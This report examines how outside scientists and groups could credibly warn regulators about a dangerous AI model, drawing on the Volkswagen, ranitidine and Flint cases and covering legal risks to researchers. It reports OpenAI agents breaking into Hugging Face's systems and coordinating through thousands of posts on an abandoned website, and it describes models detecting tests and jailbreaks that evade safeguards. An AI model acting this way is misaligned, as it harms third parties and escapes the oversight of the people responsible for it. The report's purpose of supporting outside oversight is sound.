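# How outside scientists could credibly flag a dangerous AI model without privileged access

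## What an outside warning is and what it must show

An outside warning is a report by someone who does not work for an AI developer, and has no special access to its model, that the model is dangerous or that the developer has failed to control it. A model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. It takes in text, images or other data and produces text or computer code, and it can also take actions when it has tools. Academics, security specialists, journalists and nonprofit groups can issue such warnings, usually to a regulator, a legislator or the developer.

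Warning about a model from outside is difficult because the developer holds most of the evidence. Developers publish some of it in system cards, which report a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and in safety frameworks, which set out what the company will do when its models reach given levels of risk. But Anthropic, the developer of Claude, conceded in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Companies also use models internally, where the public cannot observe them. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported the view of two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, that laboratories often run these internal models without safeguards, meaning the training, filters and account controls that should stop a model from causing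 or assisting harm.

Regulators cannot close this gap by investigating every worry. Most expertise in the safety of advanced models is at the companies that build them (Fortune, 2026). Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that neither governments nor independent researchers could validate companies' internal safety tests, because the companies did not release them in a form others could rerun. Officials therefore have to choose which warnings to pursue, usually knowing little more than the people who sent them.

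### Levels of access

An outside researcher is someone who studies a model without being employed or commissioned by its developer. How much they can learn depends on their access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by access rather than profession, since the same party may have different access in different incidents.

Anyone can use a public chat page or, for a fee, an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and collect the replies. Studying a model only through its inputs and outputs is called black-box testing. A researcher with an API can send one request hundreds of times and count the results, but cannot see whether a refusal comes from the model's training, from hidden instructions that the company places ahead of the user's text, or from a separate filter. Charnock,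 Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards on a released product can hide the model's capabilities, and that caps on the number of requests may leave a tester with too few results for sound statistics. Any sample of requests covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting the model to show what it can do.

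*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that external researchers and users often see real-world behavior that may never appear in a controlled test, which gives the public view one advantage.

Some developers publish the weights of their models, as with Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine a model's replies. Anyone with enough hardware can run a private copy, which the developer can't alter or withdraw. Researchers can read the intermediate values the model computes as it produces an answer, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues call this white-box access and report that it can uncover dangerous capabilities that tests of inputs and outputs miss. However, published weights do not usually come with the training data or the developer's internal test records, and researchers can't use this method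 on models whose weights stay on company servers.

Developers also give selected outsiders more access than the public gets. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has supported independent testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Depending on the terms, testers may receive a version without refusal training, switch off the filters, or read the raw chain of thought, the working text a model generates before its answer. They seldom have much time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Testing a nearly finished model is also too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this point with an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face,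 a company that hosts AI models. The behavior arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it.

On-site access is the newest arrangement. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's on-site assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought, transcripts of past training and test runs, and safety documents. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces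 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

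Researcher programs and on-site work both give privileged access, which the public lacks and the developer grants on its own terms. Those terms often restrict publication. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask it to redact other non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say that evidence had been redacted. Outside researchers see much less, but no developer can edit their reports.

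### Whistleblowers and commissioned auditors

A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) brings together evidence about the Hugging Face break-in from an employee, auditors and outside researchers.

The employee worked at OpenAI and said, in a remark published by Time magazine, that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while." Employees can know such things directly, but they owe their company confidentiality and may lose their jobs for speaking, and the public can rarely check what they say. A group made up mostly of current and former OpenAI employees raised this problem in a 2024 open letter on the "right to warn". Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) that they urged AI companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. An outside researcher breaks no duty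 of confidence to the developer, though they may face other legal trouble.

The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research independently audited the incident using information from OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit of an advanced AI developer as rigorous third-party checking of its safety claims and practices, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit of the break-in did not have that level of access. According to The New York Times, as cited by Senator Richard Blumenthal, OpenAI dictated the terms and supplied data for only one week of the operation. Commissioned audits will still become more common, because an Illinois law, SB 315, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission them from January 2028 and to publish summaries (MINT, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

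The outside researchers worked from public posts by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools, often for hours without supervision. On an abandoned German website, they found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks to exchange messages. The researchers could not see the instructions behind the posts, but they found weeks of activity that OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged, without the company's permission or help.

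### Four kinds of claim

"This model is dangerous" can mean several things, and good evidence for one of them may be worthless for another. Most warnings make at least one of these claims:

- The model has a dangerous capability, an ability that could cause severe harm if someone used it. Example: given only a hospital's web address, the model finds an unknown flaw in its server and breaks in.
- The model behaves dangerously unprompted. Example: an agent whose user asked it to speed up a program copies the company's passwords to an outside website.
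- The model's safeguards fail. Example: a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent gives correct instructions when the user puts the request in the form of a school play.
- The developer has broken a law or its own published commitment. Example: a company whose safety framework promises test results before every release puts out a model without them.

A claim about capability is the easiest kind to prove and the hardest to refute. One success that an expert can verify shows the model can do the task, provided the tester did not supply the difficult part. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't do it. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that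 these tasks alone could not set a limit. An outside researcher using a public API has the added problem that a refusal can look like inability.

Evidence that a model can do something dangerous does not show that it is inclined to. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists tests of expert capability separately from tests of propensity, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. To show that a model does something dangerous unprompted, a researcher needs the full record of what it had been told, because an instruction to pursue a goal no matter what can produce behavior that the researcher mistakes for spontaneous. Outsiders also cannot tell from twenty thousand posts on a website whether the behavior behind them was common or rare, because only OpenAI knows how many agents were running at the time.

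The natural way to show that safeguards fail is to show that the model refuses a plain request but answers a disguised version of it, and to report how often the disguise works. Someone with the right expertise must then confirm that the answer is correct, since fluent but useless instructions for a weapon would show a gap in the safeguards but little danger. This evidence doesn't show what the model would do on its own.

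To show that a developer broke a law or a promise, outsiders need the exact text of the obligation and proof of what the developer did, but they may not need to test the model. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations of a model. Charnock and colleagues compare that with the week or less that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference is a fair reason to question the developer, but it does not establish a breach, because "most" allows exceptions and an official would have to decide whether one applied.

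### Five tests of credibility

An official who receives a warning from a stranger cannot rely on the sender's reputation and often cannot repeat the work behind the warning. Five properties of the warning help the official decide whether to pursue it.

An outside warning should name the task, the date, the settings, the number of attempts and the number of successes, so that a critic could show it to be wrong. A claim like "The model helps hackers" is too vague for an official to check.

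Others should be able to repeat the finding. Charnock and colleagues stress that independent replication needs stable access to the same version of a model, but users of a public API do not control which version they get. A developer may change or retire a model within weeks, or block the request that a researcher has just reported. Complete records made at the time then have to replace a second run. This also applies to behavior in the wild. Nobody can rerun the agents on the German website, but other people can examine saved copies of the posts.

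An outside warning should attribute its finding to a named model, which is hard when the evidence is a trace on the internet. The agents on the German site called themselves OpenAI's, but that alone is weak evidence because anyone can type a company's name, and the name doesn't identify a model. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of the activity by June and cut off the agents' access. If OpenAI's records confirm that, the attribution becomes far stronger.

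The possible harm should be severe enough to matter to the body that receives the warning. Novelty is a poor guide to severity. Mythos 5 set records in METR's tests, but METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A break-in at another company is different because the harm has already happened and may be a crime.

The author of a warning should declare their interests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Outside researchers should also disclose their conflicts, which may instead bias them against the company, such as a job with a competitor, a security product to sell, a bet against the company's shares, or funding from a group that campaigns for a ban. Transluce's statement about its OpenAI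 pilot is a good model. Transluce takes no payment, but it discloses that OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices and workspace. A declared interest does not make a finding false, but it helps the official decide how much independent checking to seek before acting.

### What a warning has to justify

A warning has to justify only the next official step, which may be just a request for information. It can meet these tests and still fall well short of proving that a model is dangerous.

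Blumenthal's letter of September 9, 2026 shows how small that step can be. By then the senator had the researchers' report of the posts, press accounts of the restricted audit, and OpenAI's own disclosures. Blumenthal asked the company to list every website and channel its agents had used to coordinate, to explain how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages, to say when it first learned that the agents might have used other sites, and to state whether the auditors had received complete logs. OpenAI had until September 24 to answer. Some of the letter's language goes further than the evidence supports, and Blumenthal also used it to argue for the senator's own bill to make independent audits mandatory. But the questions are well chosen, because OpenAI could answer nearly all of them from its records and the outside researchers could not.

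Regulators, too, often start with only black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* gives as its typical example of such an investigator an external regulator who is called in after an incident and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to learn more. An outside researcher can give that regulator a reason to seek cooperation and a list of records to ask for. Some official routes require more than others. In the European Union, a panel of independent experts can send the European Commission a formal warning called a qualified alert, which must give reasons. The evidence a researcher needs before raising an alarm also depends on how much disruption a false alarm would cause. Asking a company for its logs takes up some of its staff's time, while an order to withdraw a model would disrupt everyone who relies on it.

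## Outside warnings that led to official action in other fields

Regulators of cars, medicines and drinking water have long dealt with warnings from outsiders. Between 2014 and 2020, three such warnings led to official action in the United States, although the company or authority concerned at first disputed each one. US law also gives the public a right to petition some regulators and receive an answer.

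### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to know how much nitrogen oxide European diesel cars emitted on American roads. Nitrogen oxides contribute to smog and respiratory disease. European Commission researchers had already found that diesel cars in Europe exceeded their limits by an average of four to seven times on certain test routes. The ICCT turned to engineers at West Virginia University, who proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

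For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars, which they called Vehicles A, B and C. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identified the models as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The engineers checked each car for fault codes, fitted it with a portable exhaust analyzer, and drove it over five fixed routes in California, including highways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove Vehicle B nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State.

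The legal limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Vehicle A exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and Vehicle B by 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. Vehicle C stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times as much. On the long trip, Vehicle B averaged six times the limit, though it complied on flat stretches with the cruise control on.

Hills, traffic and hard acceleration all raise emissions, so high readings on the road did not by themselves point to cheating. Vehicles A and B also took the official test at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory, where a car drives in place on rollers. Both passed easily, emitting about half the permitted amount or less. Because the same two cars passed in the laboratory and failed on the road, wear or a faulty part was an unlikely explanation. Cold engines usually pollute more, but they could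 not explain the road results either, because the engineers had started those tests with warm engines. The laboratory sessions also let the engineers check their portable analyzer against better instruments.

Thompson and colleagues did not name any manufacturer. They warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they tested, each of which had a different manufacturer or pollution-control system.

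Volkswagen described its response in a statement of facts it accepted as part of its plea agreement with the Justice Department. Its diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that recognized the official test and ran the full pollution controls only then. Employees learned of the West Virginia results in March 2014. In April, members of an internal task force showed a supervisor what fines the company might face if regulators discovered the software. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate.

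The California board, working with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), ran more tests of its own and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. In October 2014, Volkswagen employees told the board that driving patterns and technical issues explained the difference. The company also offered several supposed fixes. It described one software update from about that time to regulators as an improvement, but the update used the steering wheel's angle to detect official tests more reliably.

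No manufacturer may sell a new car in the United States without an EPA certificate, and the regulators threatened to withhold it from Volkswagen's 2016 models. On August 19, 2015, a Volkswagen employee departed from a script that supervisors had approved the day before and told California officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently in laboratory tests than on the road. A supervisor admitted on September 3 that the cars had a defeat device. The EPA issued a notice of violation on September 18, sixteen months after the West Virginia report.

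The notice covered about 482,000 cars, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution. The regulators credited the university and the ICCT with raising the questions that led them to the software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* lists a settlement of up to $14.7 billion in June 2016. In January 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

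The outside researchers found a discrepancy but did not say what caused it. Finding the cause took a regulator that had a laboratory, kept asking questions and could stop sales. Official checks had missed the problem for years, including manufacturers' own tests of cars in use and the EPA's spot checks, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year. A week after the notice, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

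Even after the West Virginia study, the California board accepted a false assurance about Volkswagen's diesels. In January 2015 it refused to certify the larger 3.0-liter models until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees did so in March, and the board approved the cars the next day, but these cars also had a defeat device. The university had not tested that engine, so the board had no outside measurement with which to check Audi's claim.

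### Ranitidine

Ranitidine, best known as Zantac, reduces stomach acid. In 2019 the online pharmacy Valisure, which tests every batch of medicine it sells, found that ranitidine tablets produced NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. According to *Valisure Detects NDMA in Ranitidine* (2019), the company first told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in June. In September it formally petitioned for a recall of every ranitidine product.

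The FDA's limit for NDMA in medicines was 96 nanograms a day. In the petition, Valisure (2019) reported 2.4 million to 3.3 million nanograms per tablet in nine products from several manufacturers and store brands, more than 25,000 times the daily limit. It used a method the FDA recommended for detecting NDMA, in which the laboratory heats a sample to 130 °C for 15 minutes, then separates the vapors and identifies them by mass.

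Ranitidine, however, breaks down when heated, and its fragments can combine into NDMA, so the test itself was producing most of the NDMA it measured. Valisure suspected this and said so in the petition. It repeated the work at body temperature, 37 °C, and detected no NDMA in a tablet, either alone or in simulated stomach fluid. NDMA appeared only when the laboratory added a large amount of sodium nitrite, a salt related to the nitrite in processed meat. It then measured 23,600 nanograms at one concentration of sodium nitrite and 304,500 at twice that concentration. The negative results did not show that the tablets were within the daily limit for NDMA, because the cooler method could not detect less than 100 nanograms, slightly more than that limit.

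Valisure nevertheless put the three million figure on the first page. It also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because the petition asked the FDA to require independent chemical testing of medicines, the service that sets Valisure apart from other pharmacies.

In its first public notice, *Zantac (ranitidine)* (2019), the FDA said that some ranitidine products contained NDMA "at low levels". On October 2, the agency warned that an outside laboratory had produced very high readings by using higher temperatures, Brennan (2019) reported in *FDA Warns Against Certain Methods for Testing Zantac for Carcinogen*. The FDA published a different test that avoided the problem. In November, it compared the amounts of NDMA in ranitidine to those in grilled or smoked meat, according to Brennan (2020) in *FDA seeks withdrawal of heartburn drugs due to new carcinogen concerns*.

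Valisure's headline figure was no longer credible by then, but its concern was still valid. The FDA tested about 180 samples with suitable methods and found NDMA at 0.013 to 2.97 parts per million. For someone taking 300 milligrams of ranitidine a day, the limit works out to 0.32 parts per million. Forty-six samples exceeded it, and the worst contained about nine times the limit. The FDA (2020) reported these figures in a letter, where it also acknowledged that it had posted the unsuitable method itself, for use on a group of blood pressure drugs.

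The letter was a reply to a petition that the FDA had received on January 2, 2020, from a second laboratory, Emery Pharma. Emery Pharma had reasoned that if ranitidine formed NDMA in a hot instrument, it might also form some in a hot delivery truck. The FDA's storage tests supported this. At 40 °C and high humidity, NDMA levels rose in every product within two weeks, and in one batch they rose over five months at room temperature.

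On April 1, 2020, the FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine from the US market. It had no legal power to order a recall in this situation. The FDA said that many of the samples it tested had acceptable levels of the contaminant NDMA, but that it could not know how, or for how long, any given package had been stored. It credited outside laboratories with prompting the new tests. In November 2025, the FDA approved a reformulated version of the drug.

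Valisure correctly reported that ranitidine is unstable but overstated the amount of NDMA in a tablet by a factor of thousands. Its petition was still useful because it gave the test temperature, the lot numbers, and the results that weakened its case as well as those that supported it. FDA chemists could therefore see why the figure was too high and still investigate the underlying chemistry. The petition would have been much easier to dismiss if it had given only the NDMA figure.

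### Lead in Flint's water

In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, then under a state-appointed emergency manager, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began using water from the Flint River. The city did not add a corrosion inhibitor, a chemical that helps keep lead pipes from leaching lead into the water. Residents soon complained about the water's color and smell, and some reported rashes.

Under federal rules, a water system had to act if more than a tenth of its samples from high-risk homes contained over 15 parts per billion of lead. Flint's official 90th-percentile figure for the first half of 2015 was 11, below the limit. But state officials had told the city to leave out two high readings that would have put it over.

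LeeAnne Walters, a Flint resident whose tap water had tested extremely high for lead, contacted Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech. In August 2015 his team sent 300 sampling kits to Flint. Residents filled the bottles after the water had stood in their pipes for at least six hours, and returned more than 250 for laboratory analysis. A tenth of the samples contained about 25 parts per billion of lead or more. Worried households may have been more likely to volunteer, which would push that figure up. But the official survey was supposed to target homes with lead pipes and Edwards's team did not, which would push it down. A spokesman for the state environmental agency dismissed the result and suggested that the team found lead wherever it went.

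Mona Hanna-Attisha, a pediatrician at Flint's Hurley Medical Center, used the hospital's routine blood test results to check whether the lead was reaching children. She compared Flint children under five tested between January and mid-September 2013, before the city's water changed, with those tested in the same months of 2015. Using the same months mattered because children's blood lead tends to rise in summer. The share with at least 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, the level at which federal health officials recommended follow-up, had risen from 2.1% to 4.0%. Children living outside the city, whose water had not changed, showed no statistically significant increase.

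Hanna-Attisha announced the findings at a press conference on September 24. State officials replied that their own larger set of blood tests did not show this pattern. About a week later, after rechecking those records, they confirmed the rise. Flint returned to Detroit's water on October 16, less than two months after residents began filling the Virginia Tech bottles. Some residents had been complaining for well over a year.

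Both kinds of evidence were useful because the water samples pointed to the source of the lead, while the blood tests showed that people had absorbed it. It also helped that the state already had the records it needed to check Hanna-Attisha's claim and could confirm it in days. She was an outsider to the water system, but as a hospital insider she could search records that the public could not.

### Petitions as a legal right

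Valisure and Emery Pharma were able to petition the FDA because its citizen petition process is open to anyone. A petition must state the requested action and the grounds for it, and the petitioner must certify that it includes unfavorable information known to them. The FDA has 180 days to respond, but it can meet that deadline with an interim reply explaining why it has not decided. It answered Emery Pharma's petition in full in 90 days, granting the company's requests for a recall, an investigation, public information and stability tests. It denied four other requests, including a warning label and temperature-controlled shipping, mostly because the withdrawal had made them unnecessary.

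Most petitions to the FDA fail, at least in the one category for which there are good figures. The legal scholars Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found that between 2011 and 2015 the agency rejected 92% of petitions that could delay the approval of a competing drug. Brand-name manufacturers filed most of these, often to keep cheaper generics off the market, so the figure is a poor guide to how scientists with a safety concern would fare.

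Any interested person can petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate a possible safety defect in a car. The agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days, though it faces few consequences for a late decision, and it must publish its reasons for a denial. If it grants the petition, it opens an investigation, which may end in a recall.

In 2019, Brian Sparks, an investor, petitioned NHTSA to recall about half a million Tesla cars. He cited more than 200 complaints from drivers who said their cars had accelerated without warning, many of them involving crashes. NHTSA obtained data recorded by the cars and concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. It denied the petition in January 2021, long after the 120-day deadline. Tesla immediately pointed out that Sparks had bet against its shares, but the agency still examined the complaints and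 based its decision on the evidence from the cars.

The drivers' complaints were probably sincere, but their number and similarity did not establish a defect, because one common human error could account for them. Only the cars' records could show which was the cause, and Sparks did not have them. Even a failed petition like this has some value to the public, because NHTSA had to get the records and explain its answer. An outside researcher who writes to an official about an AI model often has no similar right to a reasoned reply. The European Union's expert panel offers a more structured route, but the researcher must first persuade the panel.

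### What AI has and what it lacks

The researchers in the Volkswagen, ranitidine and Flint cases could compare their results with an official number. Researchers who test AI models rarely can, because there is no general legal limit on how often a model may succeed at breaking into a server or how much it may help someone make a poison. The risk levels in a safety framework can't replace an official number, because the developer writes them and usually judges whether a model has reached them. Someone who reports a dangerous capability therefore has to argue that it matters, while the West Virginia engineers only had to compare two numbers. A warning that a company has broken a law or its own commitment is more like the engineers' case, because there is a stated rule to compare against.

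AI also lacks an accepted measuring method. Thompson and colleagues could check their portable analyzer against the instruments in California's laboratory, but testers of AI models have no such reference. Two competent teams can get different results from the same model because one puts more effort into elicitation. Even official approval of a method would not make it reliable in every case. The FDA's procedure had been suitable for blood pressure drugs but failed on ranitidine because the molecule broke down in the heat. Tests of AI can also stop working when the model changes, as METR's hardest software tasks did with Claude Mythos 5.

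Access to the product is better, though uneven. If a model's weights are published, a researcher can give a skeptic an exact copy, much as a pharmacy can set aside tablets from a numbered lot. Researchers can't keep a copy of a model that runs only on a company's servers, and the company can change it. Volkswagen altered cars already on the road while regulators were investigating them, but each car had to go to a dealer. An AI developer can replace a hosted model for every user at once.

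A few governments can repeat tests of AI models. The UK AI Security Institute has the staff to do so, but it depends on the developer's cooperation and timetable to test unreleased versions. By contrast, California's engineers could test any Volkswagen on their rollers for as long as they liked, and the FDA bought some of its ranitidine samples in shops and had inspectors collect others. An authority without its own laboratory can still ask a company for its records, but Volkswagen's false answers show the risk of relying on the company alone.

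Outside researchers can copy the design of these studies even where AI has no legal limit or standard instrument. The West Virginia team observed the same cars in an official test and in ordinary use. That comparison suits AI well because some models show evaluation awareness, meaning they can detect a test and may behave differently during it. A model may acquire this ability in training without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, whose engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests. Hanna-Attisha compared children before and after a known change, and inside and outside the area it affected. A researcher could similarly compare a model before and after an update, with an unchanged model as the control.

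Speed is a harder problem. Volkswagen sold much the same engine for years, so the evidence was still relevant after sixteen months of argument. An AI developer may replace a model long before a dispute that long ends, leaving the regulator to decide whether the finding applies to the new model.

The Volkswagen, ranitidine and Flint warnings are famous because they led to action, so we cannot use them to estimate how often outside warnings turn out to be right. Estimating that requires studies that also count false alarms.

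## Legal risks and protections for outside researchers

To test a model on a company's servers, a researcher first has to open an account and accept terms of service that usually forbid the requests a safety test needs. The most likely penalty for breaking those terms is losing the account. A lawsuit or prosecution is less likely but would be far more serious, and researchers who are not US citizens have recently risked losing their right to enter or stay in the country.

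### Losing the account

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much ordinary safety research, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The terms let companies close accounts without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. The researchers knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest work, although OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist who was documenting what he and a co-author called its "visual plagiarism problem". Southen is also an author of the safe harbor paper. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and companies may prevent the researcher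 from opening a new account with the same credit card or email address.

Longpre and colleagues also reported that some researchers chose milder tests than the risks called for, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who already did such research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up before starting. A suspension also prevents someone preparing a warning from rerunning the test when an official asks about it.

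Models with published weights avoid this problem, but they come with licenses. Meta's license for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

### Computer-crime law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access, and it allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. If a company's terms determined what counts as authorized, a researcher who broke them could violate the Act.

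The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It ruled that a Georgia police sergeant who searched a license-plate database in return for money had not violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database and his improper reason did not matter. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The court did not decide whether a contract alone can put something off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier, such as a password.

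Under this reading, a customer who sends a forbidden question through their own account is more like Van Buren than like someone who breaks into a computer system. The risk is greater for a researcher who borrows someone else's login, returns under a false name after a ban, or extracts another customer's data. Tests of hacking ability carry a separate risk, because someone who directs an AI agent to break into a stranger's server may be committing a crime even if the model does all the technical work. The researcher therefore needs to own the target or have its owner's permission.

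Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The department defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it. The policy also fits some AI research poorly, because it is less clear that weapons advice from a model counts as a security flaw than that a bug exposing users' chats does.

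OpenAI has already described unwelcome prompting as hacking. In 2024, it argued that The New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright lawsuit against the company.

### Copyright law and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In 2024, researchers and HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, supported an exemption for studying bias and other harmful behavior in AI. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these requests, also favored an exemption.

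The US Copyright Office refused to grant an exemption for AI security research, but its reasons are fairly reassuring. In the office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that the research probably did not infringe copyright. She found that researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own online services, such as through account rules, and that section 1201 probably did not apply to the research anyway. An exemption would therefore not have restored suspended accounts. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), an official of the office said the refusal was not a judgment on the policy behind the research. Researchers can cite the Register's reasoning if a company sues them, but a court could disagree with it, and an exemption would have given them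 firmer protection.

### Trade secrets, defamation and illegal test material

Under US federal trade-secret law, reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) is not an improper way to learn a secret. This protects most black-box testing. The law is less clear about extracting a model's hidden instructions. In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, for allegedly doing this with carefully written prompts. Publishing a leaked document is riskier still, because a person who publishes a secret knowing that someone obtained it improperly can also be liable, even if they have checked that the document is genuine.

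Defamation law applies to what a researcher says about the results. In the United States, a company must generally prove that a factual claim was false. If the company counts as a public figure, it must also prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. "The model gave correct instructions in 14 of 200 attempts" is much easier to defend than "the company is selling a weapon".

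Other countries protect speakers less. In Ireland and England, the defendant usually has to prove that a damaging statement is true. *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that a US appeals court lifted an order blocking the social media company X from suing the watchdog group Media Matters in Ireland. The court found that the group had waited too long to object. US courts will not enforce a foreign defamation judgment that falls short of American free-speech standards, but a researcher with property or work abroad may still have to defend a case there.

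Some tests are illegal whatever the purpose. US law makes it a crime to produce or possess sexual images of children and has no general exemption for researchers, so nobody can lawfully test an image model by seeing whether it will make them. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorized testers check whether models can produce such images. Collecting information useful to terrorists can also be a crime in Britain, although academic research may count as a reasonable excuse. In the United States, asking a chatbot how to make a nerve agent is usually legal, but making the substance to check the answer generally isn't, so an expert has to assess the written answer instead.

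### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The best-known American lawsuit over this kind of research is the social media company X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse. CCDH used an automated tool to collect posts from ten accounts that X, then called Twitter, had reinstated, and estimated in 2023 that these accounts would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. X also said that CCDH had used another organization's login to search posts through Brandwatch, a social media analysis service.

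X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023, accusing it of breaking X's terms of service, violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and interfering with X's contract with Brandwatch. X sought at least tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost because of CCDH's reports, but it did not sue for defamation. In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024), Judge Charles Breyer dismissed every claim. He wrote, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X's lawyers had conceded that the company could not have pointed to such losses if CCDH had collected the posts but published nothing. Breyer applied California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts quickly dismiss weak claims aimed at speech on public issues. He rejected the CFAA claim because the cost of X's internal investigation was not the kind of technological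 harm the law covers.

X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that the judges seemed skeptical of the company's case at a hearing on September 30, 2026. The court had not ruled by early December, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, has filed briefs supporting CCDH.

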